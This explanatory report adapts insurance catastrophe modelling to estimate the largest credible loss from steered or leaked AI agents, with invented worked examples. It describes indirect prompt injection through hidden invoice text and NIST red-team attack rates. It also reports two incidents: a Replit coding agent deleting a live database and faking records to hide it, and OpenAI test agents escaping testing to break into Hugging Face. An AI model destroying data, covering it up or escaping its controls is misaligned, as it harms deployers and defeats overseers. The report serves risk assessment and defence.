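# Estimating the maximum credible loss from a compromised AI agent deployment

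## What a compromised agent is and how catastrophe models work

The maximum credible loss from a compromised AI agent deployment is the largest loss that an informed reviewer could not dismiss as implausible, once an outsider has taken control of the agent or obtained its secrets. Companies need this figure because they now let AI systems pay invoices, change software and read customer records, often with nobody checking each step. There are few past claims to base it on. Insurers had the same problem with hurricanes, and later with cyberattacks, and turned to catastrophe models, which are computer simulations that combine possible disasters with the property they could damage. Estimates for AI agents borrow from those models.

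### Agents and the firms behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as sending payments or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 call for evidence from NIST, the US standards agency, uses much the same definition. The ability to act is what matters for a loss estimate. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates "information risk", where a system only produces text that a person may or may not use, from "action risk", where the system can cause the loss itself. Zhu's scale rises from chatbots to assistants that prepare an action and wait for approval, then agents that carry out transactions alone, teams of agents, and finally agents that run machinery. The same underlying model can be used at any of these levels, and it poses a much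 larger risk inside a payment system than when it drafts letters for a clerk to check, where the risk is modest.

That underlying model is a foundation model, a large general model that can do many kinds of work. Most firms rent one from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The firm that uses the agent is the deployer, though a separate software company often builds it. A deployment is one organisation's installation of an agent, with its model, tools, data and permissions. For example, a wholesaler might deploy an agent that reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the order and releases the payment. Thousands of other firms may use the same model.

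### Steered agents and leaked agents

A steered agent acts on an outsider's instructions. One common route is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read as it works. NIST's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 traces the weakness to the fact that the model receives the developer's instructions and outside data as one input, with no clear separation between them. An invoice with hidden text about new bank details may be enough to send the wholesaler's next payment to a thief. An outsider can also poison a model's training data, tamper with a component such as the connector to the accounting software, or log in with stolen credentials.

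A leaked agent is one whose secrets have been exposed. These may be its credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to log in to other systems), the data it holds, or its model's weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model itself). Most deployers rent their model, so theft of weights is mainly a worry for providers and for firms that run a model on their own machines.

The wholesaler can stop the false payments by switching off a steered agent, and it can cancel a stolen key. But switching off the agent does not recover a stolen customer file, and the loss may keep growing for as long as strangers have a use for the file.

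One kind of compromise often leads to the other. NIST's testers planted instructions telling an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and the agent frequently obeyed, so steering it caused a leak. A leak can also lead to steering, because whoever holds a leaked key may be able to give the agent orders. An estimator who writes a separate scenario for each kind and adds up the losses can easily count the same loss twice.

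### Mistakes, outages and why insurers pool them

Agents can also cause losses with no outsider involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy the airline then had to honour, and a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The Replit agent then faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion, which makes it hard to call the incident an honest mistake, but no outsider was involved. NIST also lists models that do harm without hostile input separately from models that encounter hostile data or were trained on poisoned data. Outages are a separate category, in which the provider's service goes down, the agent does nothing, and the wholesaler pays its suppliers late.

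An agent can be compromised without anyone breaking into the network. A planted sentence can make the wholesaler's agent redirect a payment, for example, which is why Zhu counts prompt injection among the losses that need no network breach.

Insurers' tools often mix all four cases. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, sorts AI losses into six "event families". It puts prompt injection in the same family as deepfake fraud, and a poisoned foundation model in the same family as a plain outage. Leaks of confidential data appear alongside hallucination in the families for bad output and bad decisions.

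There are decent reasons for this. A claim depends on what the customer lost and on the wording of the policy, and Laux and colleagues point out that a breach caused by poor guardrails is just as real as one that somebody ordered. Whether a shared model stops working or behaves wrongly, the insurer needs the same list of customers who depend on it. The cases may also be hard to tell apart afterwards, because without good logs nobody can show what the agent had read before it acted. Still, anyone using such a tool's "AI catastrophe" figure to estimate the loss from compromised agents has to find out how much of it comes from outages.

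### Pooling, and what breaks it

An insurer charges customers a premium in advance and promises to pay for certain losses up to a policy limit. This business depends on pooling many customers' risks. Suppose that 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and that the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the number of claims typically varies by only about 10 (the standard deviation). Leaving expenses aside, a premium of $10,000 from each firm covers the average, and a modest reserve covers the excess in nearly every bad year.

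If the 1% annual chance instead comes from a single event that hits all 10,000 firms or none, the insurer's average payout is still $100 million a year. But it pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion about once a century.

Much weaker links do damage too. Write σ² for the variance of one policy's yearly loss and ρ for the correlation between any two policies. The average loss per policy, over n policies, then has the variance

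σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

Adding customers shrinks 1/n towards zero but doesn't change ρ. With 10,000 firms, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to about 100, as large as the expected total, and selling more policies hardly reduces that ratio. This is why Trout and colleagues list a large number of independent exposures among the conditions that make a risk insurable. Insurers use "accumulation" to mean the build-up of exposure across many policies that one event could hit together. AI agents are exposed to accumulation because so many of them run on the same few models.

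Insurers pass some of this risk on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) explained that passing on rare, huge losses lets an insurer hold less capital in reserve and write more policies. A reinsurer can diversify by covering both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which are unrelated. It is harder to see what would offset a flaw in an AI model that firms use on every continent.

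### The four parts of a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model uses simulation to make up for missing historical data. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* (2025), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, divides the model into modules for hazard (events), exposure, vulnerability (damage) and financial terms.

**Events.** Hurricane modellers use weather records and physics to build a catalogue of storms, most of which have never happened. Each storm has a strength, a path, an annual rate and a footprint, which gives the force of the wind at every place the storm crosses. A catalogue may contain hundreds of thousands of events, and the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) warns against reading it as a forecast. For an agent, the event is an attack or a leak. Laux and colleagues describe cyber events by four elements: an attacker, a method, a shared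 technology through which the harm can spread, and the harm. The footprint is then a list of deployments, such as those that use a certain connector.

The comparison with storms is weakest for the annual rate, because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to defenses. When NIST and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. A rate measured with last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to next year's rate.

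**Exposure.** For a house, the insurer records details such as the address, insured value and type of construction. The model fills in missing details with default assumptions about buildings in the area, and NAIC (2024) cautions that each assumption makes the result less certain. For an agent, the equivalent is its authority. Zhu proposes that insurers ask what the deployer has delegated to the agent, which systems it may change and which approvals it needs first. Outsiders can see little of this. Laux and colleagues write that a scan from the internet can show that a company uses Claude, but cannot easily show what for. The wholesaler with its invoice agent and a rival that uses the same model to write product descriptions would look alike to such a scan.

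A damage function is an equation that converts wind speed into the share of a building's value that the storm destroys. That share depends on the building, and stronger connections between roof and wall lower it. For an agent, the matching quantity is the share of the reachable money or records that the deployer permanently loses. Payment caps lower it, as does requiring a person to approve new bank details. Engineers have tested houses in wind tunnels, but Trout and colleagues describe much of the equivalent work for AI as still to be done.

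**Financial terms.** The last step applies the deductible, which the customer bears, then the policy limit, then any reinsurance. This step carries over to agents with little change if the policy covers the loss.

RMS's *A Guide to Catastrophe Modelling* (2008), from one of the large modelling firms, follows a hurricane loss from the location to the wind speed, then to the damage ratio and the policy terms. With made-up figures, one such calculation looks like this, next to the wholesaler's agent:

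| Step | A house in a hurricane | The wholesaler's invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Gusts of 120 mph at the address; yearly rate 0.2% | Hidden instructions in an invoice; yearly rate 1%, a guess |
| Exposure | House worth $400,000 | $3 million that the agent can pay out before anyone checks |
| Damage | 25% of the value, or $100,000 | 40% gone for good, or $1.2 million |
| Financial terms | Deductible $8,000; insurer pays $92,000 | Deductible $100,000, limit $1 million; insurer pays $1 million and the wholesaler bears $200,000 |
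| Average yearly cost to the insurer | $184 | $10,000 |

The model repeats this for every event and every policy, then adds up each event's losses across all policies. These totals include accumulation, since one storm can damage many neighbouring roofs. Insurers use the full list of losses to calculate the yearly chance of losing more than any given amount.

### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane models existed before 1992, but few insurers relied on them, and most looked at past claims instead. The industry "tended to look at what just happened versus what could happen," the modeller Karen Clark recalled in PropertyCasualty360 (2012). Insurers based their worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which had cost them about $4 billion in 1989. Clark said reinsurers asked their clients for nothing more detailed than premiums by state and line of business.

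Then Andrew hit Florida. Clark's firm, AIR, faxed its clients an estimate of $13 billion in insured losses, and the reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012). The bill came to $15.5 billion. NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025), which include a primer on catastrophe models, give the same figure and record that the losses helped to push several insurers into insolvency. (The regulators' shorter guide has $20 billion, with no explanation of the difference.)

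One storm is limited evidence of a model's accuracy, and AIR's figure was about a sixth too low. But the worst case based on Hugo was too low by a factor of nearly four, and insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators all adopted the models afterwards. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued within months that the damage should not have surprised any insurer and that Andrew was far from the "Big One". Current estimates support this. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports that modellers put the insured loss from a repeat of Andrew at $70 billion to $100 billion, and at more than $200 billion if the storm passed 50 miles further north and hit Miami directly.

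The loss record for AI agents looks rather like Florida's before Hurricane Andrew. Trout and colleagues report only demonstrations of attacks that could disrupt agents everywhere at once, and none has led to a major loss. An insurer that treated the worst loss on record as the worst possible would repeat the mistake insurers made with Hurricane Hugo.

### Who needs the number

The wholesaler needs the estimate to decide how much the agent can pay out before a person checks and how much insurance to buy. If it could not survive losing $3 million, it should first lower the payout limit, then decide how much insurance to buy for the remaining risk. The estimate has to include everything the wholesaler would lose, whether or not a policy would cover it.

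An insurer cares about its own share of the loss, first on each policy and then across all its customers. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control this accumulation with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. An estimate of the maximum loss would give them a basis for setting those limits, and two surveys suggest that they need one. In one, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in the other, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

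A reinsurer has to decide how much of many insurers' exposure to take on, and at what price, when one event could bring claims from all of them. Supervisors want to know whether insurers would stay solvent. European rules, for instance, base capital requirements on a loss expected only once in 200 years. Supervisors can also look across the whole market and may find exposure building up that no single insurer can see.

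Model developers are in a different position because one flaw in a model could harm a developer's customers all in the same week. A developer has to decide how much testing and how many safeguards a release needs, and how much liability cover to hold. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, to cover losses that ordinary insurers could not.

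## Deciding what counts as the maximum credible loss

The term "maximum credible loss" has no single agreed meaning. Sølvsten and Herwig (2022), in *The great confusion in loss estimation*, listed nine terms that property insurers commonly use for a large loss at one site and found no shared standard for estimating it. They define maximum credible loss as the most money that one major insured event, such as a fire, could credibly cost at a single site, but somebody must still decide what is credible. The confusion dates back to at least 1969, when McGuinness, in *Is “Probable Maximum Loss” (PML) a Useful Concept?*, reported on four years spent collecting definitions of probable maximum loss from more than 100 underwriters and executives, no two of whom fully agreed.

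The same four possible attacks can give a maximum credible loss of $20 million, $60 million, $156 million or $300 million, depending on the measure used.

### Asking which safeguards fail

Property insurers usually imagine a fire and choose which protections to assume still work. *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late*, by the insurance broker Korn (2018), starts with the normal loss expectancy, where all protections work. The probable maximum loss (PML) allows for one fault, such as a closed valve on one sprinkler system. For the maximum foreseeable loss (MFL), the sprinklers fail, the fire department doesn't arrive, and the fire burns until it meets a large firewall or open ground, or runs out of fuel.

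This scale works quite well for agents. The wholesaler's invoice agent, for example, has a payout limit of $3 million. A filter searches incoming invoices for hidden instructions, and a clerk watches for odd payments. If both work, a thief might still get one false invoice paid, for perhaps $20,000. If the filter misses the attack but the clerk soon raises the alarm, the agent may still pay out the full $3 million, but the bank may recover 60% of it, so the PML is $1.2 million. If the clerk misses the attack too, the MFL is $3 million. The payout limit contains the loss as the firewall does, provided that the agent can't change it.

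Without such a limit, the three figures on the scale can be identical. Korn points out that for a wooden building with no sprinklers, all three could equal the full value of the site. The same is true for an agent with unrestricted use of the company's bank accounts.

The PML suits routine decisions, such as pricing cover, if there is good evidence that the safeguards work. The MFL is better for decisions that could ruin somebody, such as setting the payout limit. Korn notes that underwriters who offer large amounts of cover on well-protected sites tend to use the MFL because they have more to lose. Steered agents are a further reason to prefer the MFL, because an attacker can rewrite the hidden text until it gets past the filter, whereas a fire coincides with a closed valve only by chance.

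Anyone who receives a PML has to check which safeguards it assumes will work. Sølvsten and Herwig's PML is harsher than Korn's because it assumes that sprinklers and alarms are ineffective, while their MFL is near the mild end of their scale. Their maximum credible loss assumes that neither the protection systems nor the firefighters help and that only the separation between structures contains the fire, which is close to what Korn calls the MFL.

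### Asking how likely the loss is

McGuinness argued that a PML has no clear meaning until somebody states a probability in numbers. Catastrophe models provide one through the exceedance curve, which gives, for each amount, the yearly chance of losing more than that. The occurrence version of the curve looks only at the largest single loss in the year:

P(largest loss in a year exceeds x) = 1 − exp(−Λ(x))

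Here Λ(x) is the sum of the annual rates of all events that would cost more than x. The formula assumes that events occur independently and at steady average rates. The chance of a year with none of these events is then exp(−Λ(x)), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−Λ(x)). When Λ(x) is small, this is almost equal to Λ(x).

Suppose that a company with a much larger deployment than the wholesaler's faces four possible events. The rates and losses are invented.

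| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False payments | 0.05 | $5m | $0.25m | 7.7% (1 in 13) |
| Corrupted order system | 0.02 | $20m | $0.40m | 3.0% (1 in 34) |
| Leaked customer file | 0.008 | $60m | $0.48m | 1.0% (about 1 in 100) |
| Takeover of core systems with the agent's credentials | 0.002 | $300m | $0.60m | 0.2% (about 1 in 500) |

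For the leaked customer file, the rates of the $60 million and $300 million events add up to 0.010. The figure in the last column is 1 − exp(−0.010), or 0.995%.

The fourth column adds up to $1.73 million, the average annual loss. An insurer that covered everything would start from this figure when setting a premium. The figure is almost no help in estimating the loss in a bad year, because no event on the list costs close to $1.73 million.

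The 1-in-200-year loss is the smallest amount that the company has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year. The chance of losing more than $20 million is about 1%, which is too high, but the chance of losing more than $60 million is 0.2%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $60 million. The $300 million event would set the figure only at a threshold of about 1 in 500 or rarer.

Solvency II, the European capital rules for insurers, applies this 1-in-200 standard to an insurer's whole business, including its investments, over one year, so the standard doesn't measure the worst that could happen to one customer. It is suitable for deciding how much capital an insurer should hold, because nobody expects an insurer to survive every conceivable year.

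As a "maximum", though, it has two serious weaknesses. First, it doesn't reflect the size of losses rarer than the chosen cut-off. If the takeover cost $3 billion instead of $300 million, the 1-in-200 loss would still be $60 million. Second, it can jump when a rate changes. If the takeover's annual rate were 0.006 instead of 0.002, the 1-in-200 loss would rise from $60 million to $300 million, while the average annual loss would rise only from $1.73 million to $2.93 million. With so few past claims, an estimator could easily get the rate of a rare attack on an agent wrong by a factor of three.

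A list of four events exaggerates these jumps, and a catalogue of hundreds of thousands gives a much smoother curve. But hurricane modellers have this problem too. Karen Clark told a 2015 conference that the PML "is not a useful number" for senior managers and that PMLs are "highly volatile", according to Artemis' *Catastrophe model gaps an opportunity for reinsurance and ILS* (2015).

Tail value at risk addresses the first weakness by averaging the losses in the worst years. In the worst 0.5% of years, the company's largest loss is $300 million about two-fifths of the time and $60 million otherwise, which averages $156 million. If the takeover cost $900 million, the average would rise to $396 million. The measure therefore suits a reinsurer comparing two portfolios that have the same 1-in-200 loss but very different losses beyond it. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*,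 recommends it to firms that sell AI subscriptions and need a reserve against months of very heavy use. However, the result depends heavily on the largest events, for which the evidence is weakest, and even more so when losses have heavy tails.

### Losses over a whole year, and a trap with percentages

The aggregate exceedance curve covers the total loss in a year, so it accounts for several losses in the same year, which the occurrence curve leaves out. With the four events above, the chance that one loss exceeds $20 million is 1.0%, and the chance that the year's total does is 1.1%. The curves are close because the events are rare, and both give a 1-in-200 figure of $60 million.

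The occurrence curve and the annual total curve diverge when smaller losses become common. If false payments cost the company $5 million every other year on average (a rate of 0.5), the chance of an annual total above $20 million would rise to 1.8%, while the chance of a single loss above $20 million would stay at 1.0%. The occurrence curve suits a contract that pays for each event separately, and the annual total curve suits a budget or a contract with a yearly limit.

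Percentages can also mislead, because they can refer to a share of losses or a share of years. McGuinness defined the PML as a loss that a stated proportion of "all cases" would not exceed, and suggested measuring it from claims, with cut-offs such as 90%, 95% or 99%. A return period counts years, including those without a loss. In the example, 99% of years bring no single loss above $20 million. But one in 40 of the losses that do occur is the $300 million takeover, so the loss that 99% of cases would not exceed is $300 million. Both figures are correct, so a report that mentions only "99% confidence" could be referring to either.

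### Fixed scenarios

An estimator can also leave out probability and estimate the loss from one specified disaster. IRMI's *Defining the Characteristics of a PML Study* calls this approach deterministic and notes that studies of earthquakes and extreme winds have often used it. Lloyd's requires the firms that manage its syndicates to do this regularly, using its Realistic Disaster Scenarios.

A fixed scenario is useful when nobody can justify an estimate of how often losses will occur, as is usually the case with AI agents. It also lets a supervisor compare many insurers on the same event and gives a company a specific event to rehearse. However, whoever writes the scenario decides how severe it is and has no scale to check that choice against. Using both kinds of measure helps a little. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Return Guidelines* (2018) describe how the regulator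 compares insurers' ranks on probable maximum loss (PML) and disaster scenarios with their ranks on other measures of exposure. A mismatch may mean that an insurer has chosen its risks well, or that it is more exposed to errors in its model.

### Legal thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, contains a definition of "catastrophic risk" that looks like a ready-made answer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets two alternative thresholds for a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage or loss above $1 billion. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm by doing one of the following:

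- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes harm that a model and other software cause together, unless the model contributed materially.

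A May 2026 copy of the state code at Counsel Stack has the same thresholds, but they may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a tougher law after its own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who relies on the definition should check the current code.

Other states have copied California's definition. New York's original act set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how lawmakers replaced this with California's version in March 2026. The Illinois legislature then passed a bill with a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect in January 2027. California's own threshold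 changed during drafting, since an earlier California State Assembly analysis gives it as more than 100 people. These thresholds are political choices about when a developer's duties should begin, and nobody derived them from a model of losses.

A compromised agent could cause more than a billion dollars in losses, but it's unclear whether the act's definition would cover them. Suppose an attacker uses one flaw to steal $1.2 million from each of 1,000 wholesalers, for a total of $1.2 billion. The agents' conduct would be theft if a human did it, but the act doesn't define "single incident", and a court might treat each theft as a separate one. A court would also have to decide whether an attacker who directs every payment counts as human oversight. "Property" includes intangible property, but the definition doesn't mention lost income, so a billion dollars in lost sales may not count.

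The $1 billion threshold suits a developer deciding which risks to assess and disclose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. For a loss estimate, the threshold only marks where the law starts to call a loss catastrophic. The real loss could be far larger, and a much smaller loss, such as $40 million, can still bankrupt a wholesaler.

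### Which figure is the maximum credible loss

In the four-event example, the maximum credible loss is $300 million, as long as an informed reviewer accepts that the takeover could happen. At a rate of 0.002 a year, the company has about a 2% chance of such a loss over ten years. If 5,000 companies faced the same risk, about ten of them would suffer it in an average year, which is too many to call the loss implausible. The $60 million figure is useful too, but people should call it the 1-in-200-year loss.

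One objection is that the list of events has no natural end, because someone can always add a fifth that costs $5 billion and happens once in 100,000 years. Overestimates also cost money, and McGuinness warned that overcautious PMLs lead insurers to buy too much reinsurance.

Fire engineers assume that a fire burns until something physical stops it, and a reviewer can do the same by asking what would stop the attacker once detection has failed. If the bank won't pay out more than $3 million, anyone who uses a larger theft as the maximum has to explain how the attacker would get around the bank's limit. Where nothing would stop the loss, the reviewer may have to set a minimum probability, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, and exclude scenarios less likely than that. This test is weaker for agents than for hurricanes because the rates for agents are largely guesses.

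Hard limits are less informative for a whole portfolio. Gomes notes that the sum of all customers' usage caps is an upper bound on what a subscription seller can lose, but a loose one, because customers rarely all reach their caps together. An insurer that adds up its policy limits gets the same kind of bound, though the total is more realistic if one flaw in a shared model could affect every customer in the same week.

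### Boundaries to fix first

Two careful people can study the same attack and produce loss estimates that differ by a factor of 20 or more, only because they counted different things. The estimator should therefore decide which losses to count before calculating anything.

The estimate also depends on whose loss is counted. If the wholesaler permanently loses $1.2 million and its insurer pays $1 million of that, the total loss is $1.2 million, the insured loss is $1 million and the wholesaler's own loss is $200,000. Adding the total and insured losses would count $1 million twice. If a customer file leaks, much of the harm may fall on the customers, and it costs the company money only if they sue or leave, or if a regulator imposes a fine. A company deciding how much insurance to buy needs to estimate its own loss before any insurance pays, including customers' claims against it.

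The estimator must also choose between direct damage and damage to the whole economy. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after September 11, 2001. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it shows how far apart the two figures can be. A government planning a backstop needs the economy-wide figure, while an insurer usually needs the direct one because its policies don't pay for a recession.

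Even economy-wide loss estimates for individual countries don't always add up to the global estimate. For some of its systemic risk scenarios, such as a volcanic eruption, Lloyd's estimates each country's loss as if the disaster struck there.

The estimator has to state both how long the attacker has to strike and how long losses keep counting. A 1-in-500-year event has about a 1-in-100 chance of happening within five years, so it can look five times as likely when the longer period is used. Lloyd's gives the probability of its systemic scenarios over five years and reports the loss of GDP over both one year and five. In its glossary, Lloyd's multiplies the five-year probability by the five-year loss and gives "average annual loss" as another name for the result, although a true annual figure would be about a fifth as large. Counting one year of losses may be enough for a steered payment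 agent, but a leaked customer file can produce claims for much longer. The estimator should also decide how far apart two thefts can be and still count as one event.

Finally, whoever makes the estimate has to decide whether to put a price on deaths. This hardly matters for an agent that handles invoices, but it does for one that controls machinery or orders medicines. An insurer would count what courts are likely to award, while a government might use the value its agencies place on preventing a death, which in the United States is usually above $10 million. The state laws avoid the issue by setting separate thresholds for people and property, and dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful value for a life. That value would have roughly doubled when New York cut its threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the $1 billion almost unchanged, which wasn't the purpose of the change.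 It is usually clearer to report deaths and injuries as a number of people and to include only the expected compensation in the money figure.

With these choices made, the wholesaler could put its maximum credible loss at $3 million. This would be its own loss, before insurance, from one campaign of false invoices over the 12 months after the first payment. The figure would apply if the filter and the clerk both failed and the bank recovered nothing. The wholesaler might also give a rate for such a loss, such as 1 in 500 a year, and label it a guess.

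## Bounding the loss from a single deployment

The wholesaler's figure of $3 million covers only false payments. Most agents can do more than pay bills, so an estimate for a whole deployment must include every loss a steered or leaked agent could cause. Before putting a price on the damage, the estimator lists what the agent can do, traces what each permission gives access to, looks for limits enforced outside the agent, and decides how long an attack could last.

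From here on, the example is an invented distributor much larger than the wholesaler. Its accounts-payable agent pays suppliers' invoices and sends refunds to customers.

### Listing permissions and tracing where they lead

The inventory covers what the agent can spend, read, change and publish. Spending includes invoices, refunds and cloud computing. Reading covers every mailbox, file and database the agent can open, including those it doesn't need for its work. Changes include editing a supplier's bank details, altering code and deleting records. Publishing covers any email the agent sends, or form it fills in on an outside website, in the company's name.

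The settings in each system are a better source for this list than policy documents, which describe what the agent should do rather than what it can do. Laux and colleagues suggest asking which connectors the company permits, whether an outside firm set up its AI workflows, and whether activity inside the network matches the company's own rules. They expect even well-meant answers to an insurer's questionnaire to be wrong or incomplete, because companies change their use of AI so quickly. An estimator inside the company has better access but the same problem, so the list should be dated and redone whenever the agent gets a new tool.

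The direct use of a permission is often the cheapest part of the damage. An agent that can read a shared mailbox, for example, can also read any passwords that staff have emailed to one another, and each password may give access to another system. The estimator follows each permission from system to system until the path ends in money, data or equipment, or reaches a limit. For the distributor, the result might look like this:

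| The agent can | Where that leads | Limit outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spend: pay invoices and refunds | $40 million in the company's bank accounts | The bank pays out at most $2 million a day |
| Read: 400,000 customer records | Claims from customers, fines, the cost of an investigation | None once the agent can open the database |
| Change: suppliers' bank details and the payment ledger | Payments stop while staff check every entry | Backups that the agent cannot reach |
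| Publish: emails to suppliers | Suppliers act on false messages | None |

### Limits that the agent cannot change

A limit counts only if it still holds when an attacker controls the agent. A sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids payments above $50,000 fails this test, because the attacker now gives the instructions. A limit in the accounting software also fails if the agent's own login can raise it. The bank's cap passes if the bank enforces it on its own systems and accepts changes only from named people, through a channel the agent can't use.

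Even a real cap may allow larger losses than it appears to. If the distributor has five accounts and the bank applies the $2 million daily cap to each one separately, an attacker could take $10 million a day. The cap also may not cover every type of payment. The simplest way to check is to attempt a payment of each type above the limit and see whether the bank refuses it.

With a daily cap, the theft can reach

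min(B, c × t)

where B is the cash within reach, c is the cap, and t is the number of days from the first false payment until payments stop. With $40 million in the accounts and a cap of $2 million, the distributor could lose everything in 20 days. The cap therefore protects the company only if somebody notices the attack well before then.

### How long an attack lasts

Companies tend to guess t from how quickly they would notice something strange on a normal working day. When estimating the maximum loss, the guess should also allow for bad luck, such as an attack that begins on the first evening of a long holiday, and reflect how the company checks its accounts. Three days is reasonable if somebody compares the bank statement with the orders every morning. If staff do this once a month, well-made false invoices might go unnoticed for weeks, and 15 days would cost $30 million.

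A warning sign also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' renewed access to the internet to July 8 and the security alert that led to their discovery to July 19. But an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant the agents' activity was. Counted from the May observation, the delay before the alert was more than seven weeks rather than 11 days.

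Somebody then has to stop the loss. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), they emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, but the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance had received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop every transfer, and staff had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. A company can estimate t better by timing its staff as they shut the agent down on an ordinary afternoon.

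Detection time matters much less for data theft. An agent can copy 400,000 records in minutes, so the loss may be the same whether an alarm goes off after three hours or three days. Limiting how many records the agent can open in an hour would reduce the loss more.

### Adding up the distributor's loss

Trout and colleagues divide an agent's losses into damage to the company's own systems, data, operations and reputation, and liability to customers, business partners or members of the public who sue. Cyber insurance policies provide a more detailed checklist. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that these policies typically cover ransom payments, business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigations and legal costs. The list also has to include the stolen money itself.

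The calculation for the distributor needs only three lines. Every input is an assumption:

| | If the bank's cap holds | If the cap fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen payments | $2m a day for 3 days = $6m | All the cash within reach = $40m |
| Exposed records | 400,000 at $50 each = $20m | 400,000 at $50 each = $20m |
| Interruption | 5 days at $1m a day = $5m | 20 days at $1m a day = $20m |
| Total | $31m | $80m |

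The $50 per record covers recovery costs (the investigation and letters to customers) and liability (legal claims and fines). The $1 million a day covers lost profit, late-payment charges and the cost of restoring the payment system. Lost profit is the right measure, rather than lost revenue, because a sale made a week late usually costs the company very little. Neither total assumes that the bank recovers any money, and neither includes the cost of false emails to suppliers.

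The totals differ by $49 million, which is how much the lower estimate depends on the bank's cap under these assumptions. This figure doesn't account for how likely the cap is to fail. If the cap failed in one of every 20 successful attacks, those failures would add an average of $2.45 million per successful attack, but the company would still need to be able to survive the full $80 million loss.

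That $49 million consists of $34 million of theft that the cap prevents and $15 million from the longer interruption. The $15 million belongs in the gap only if failure of the cap causes the delay. That is plausible, because a company with empty accounts can't pay its suppliers, and the bank may refuse to restart payments until it knows what went wrong. If the restart would take 20 days anyway, the totals would be $46 million and $80 million, and the gap would shrink to $34 million. An estimator who changes several inputs at once should work out the effect of each separately, or the company may credit the cap with savings it wouldn't provide.

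Which total to use depends on who can raise the cap. If the bank requires two directors to call in person, a reviewer could reasonably dismiss the $40 million theft, and the maximum credible loss would be closer to $31 million. If a finance manager can raise the cap through the bank's website, and the agent can read that manager's email, the company should use $80 million.

### What an exposed record costs

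The records make up almost two-thirds of the lower total if every record costs the same, but breach-cost research does not support a flat rate.

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* reports have put the average cost of a breach at very roughly $150 to $180 per record in recent years. At $160 per record, a breach of the distributor's 400,000 records would cost $64 million. But the largest breaches included in IBM's average involved only slightly more than 100,000 records, and IBM advises against applying the average to breaches of millions of records.

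Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* used nearly 200 insurance claims and found that the cost of a breach rises far more slowly than the number of records. Its model gave an expected cost of about $475,000 for 100,000 records and $1.26 million for a million, so ten times as many records cost about 2.7 times as much. For 400,000 records this works out at about $850,000, or roughly $2 each. Costs rise slowly because a company hires investigators and lawyers once, whatever the size of the breach, and most people whose records leak never make a claim.

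Those two figures for the same breach differ by a factor of 75. Using one or the other would change the distributor's lower total from $31 million to $12 million or $75 million, a wider range than the gap the bank's cap creates. Claims data probably understate the cost, since insurers don't pay for losses above the policy limit and often don't cover business lost when customers leave. Prices have also risen a good deal since 2015.

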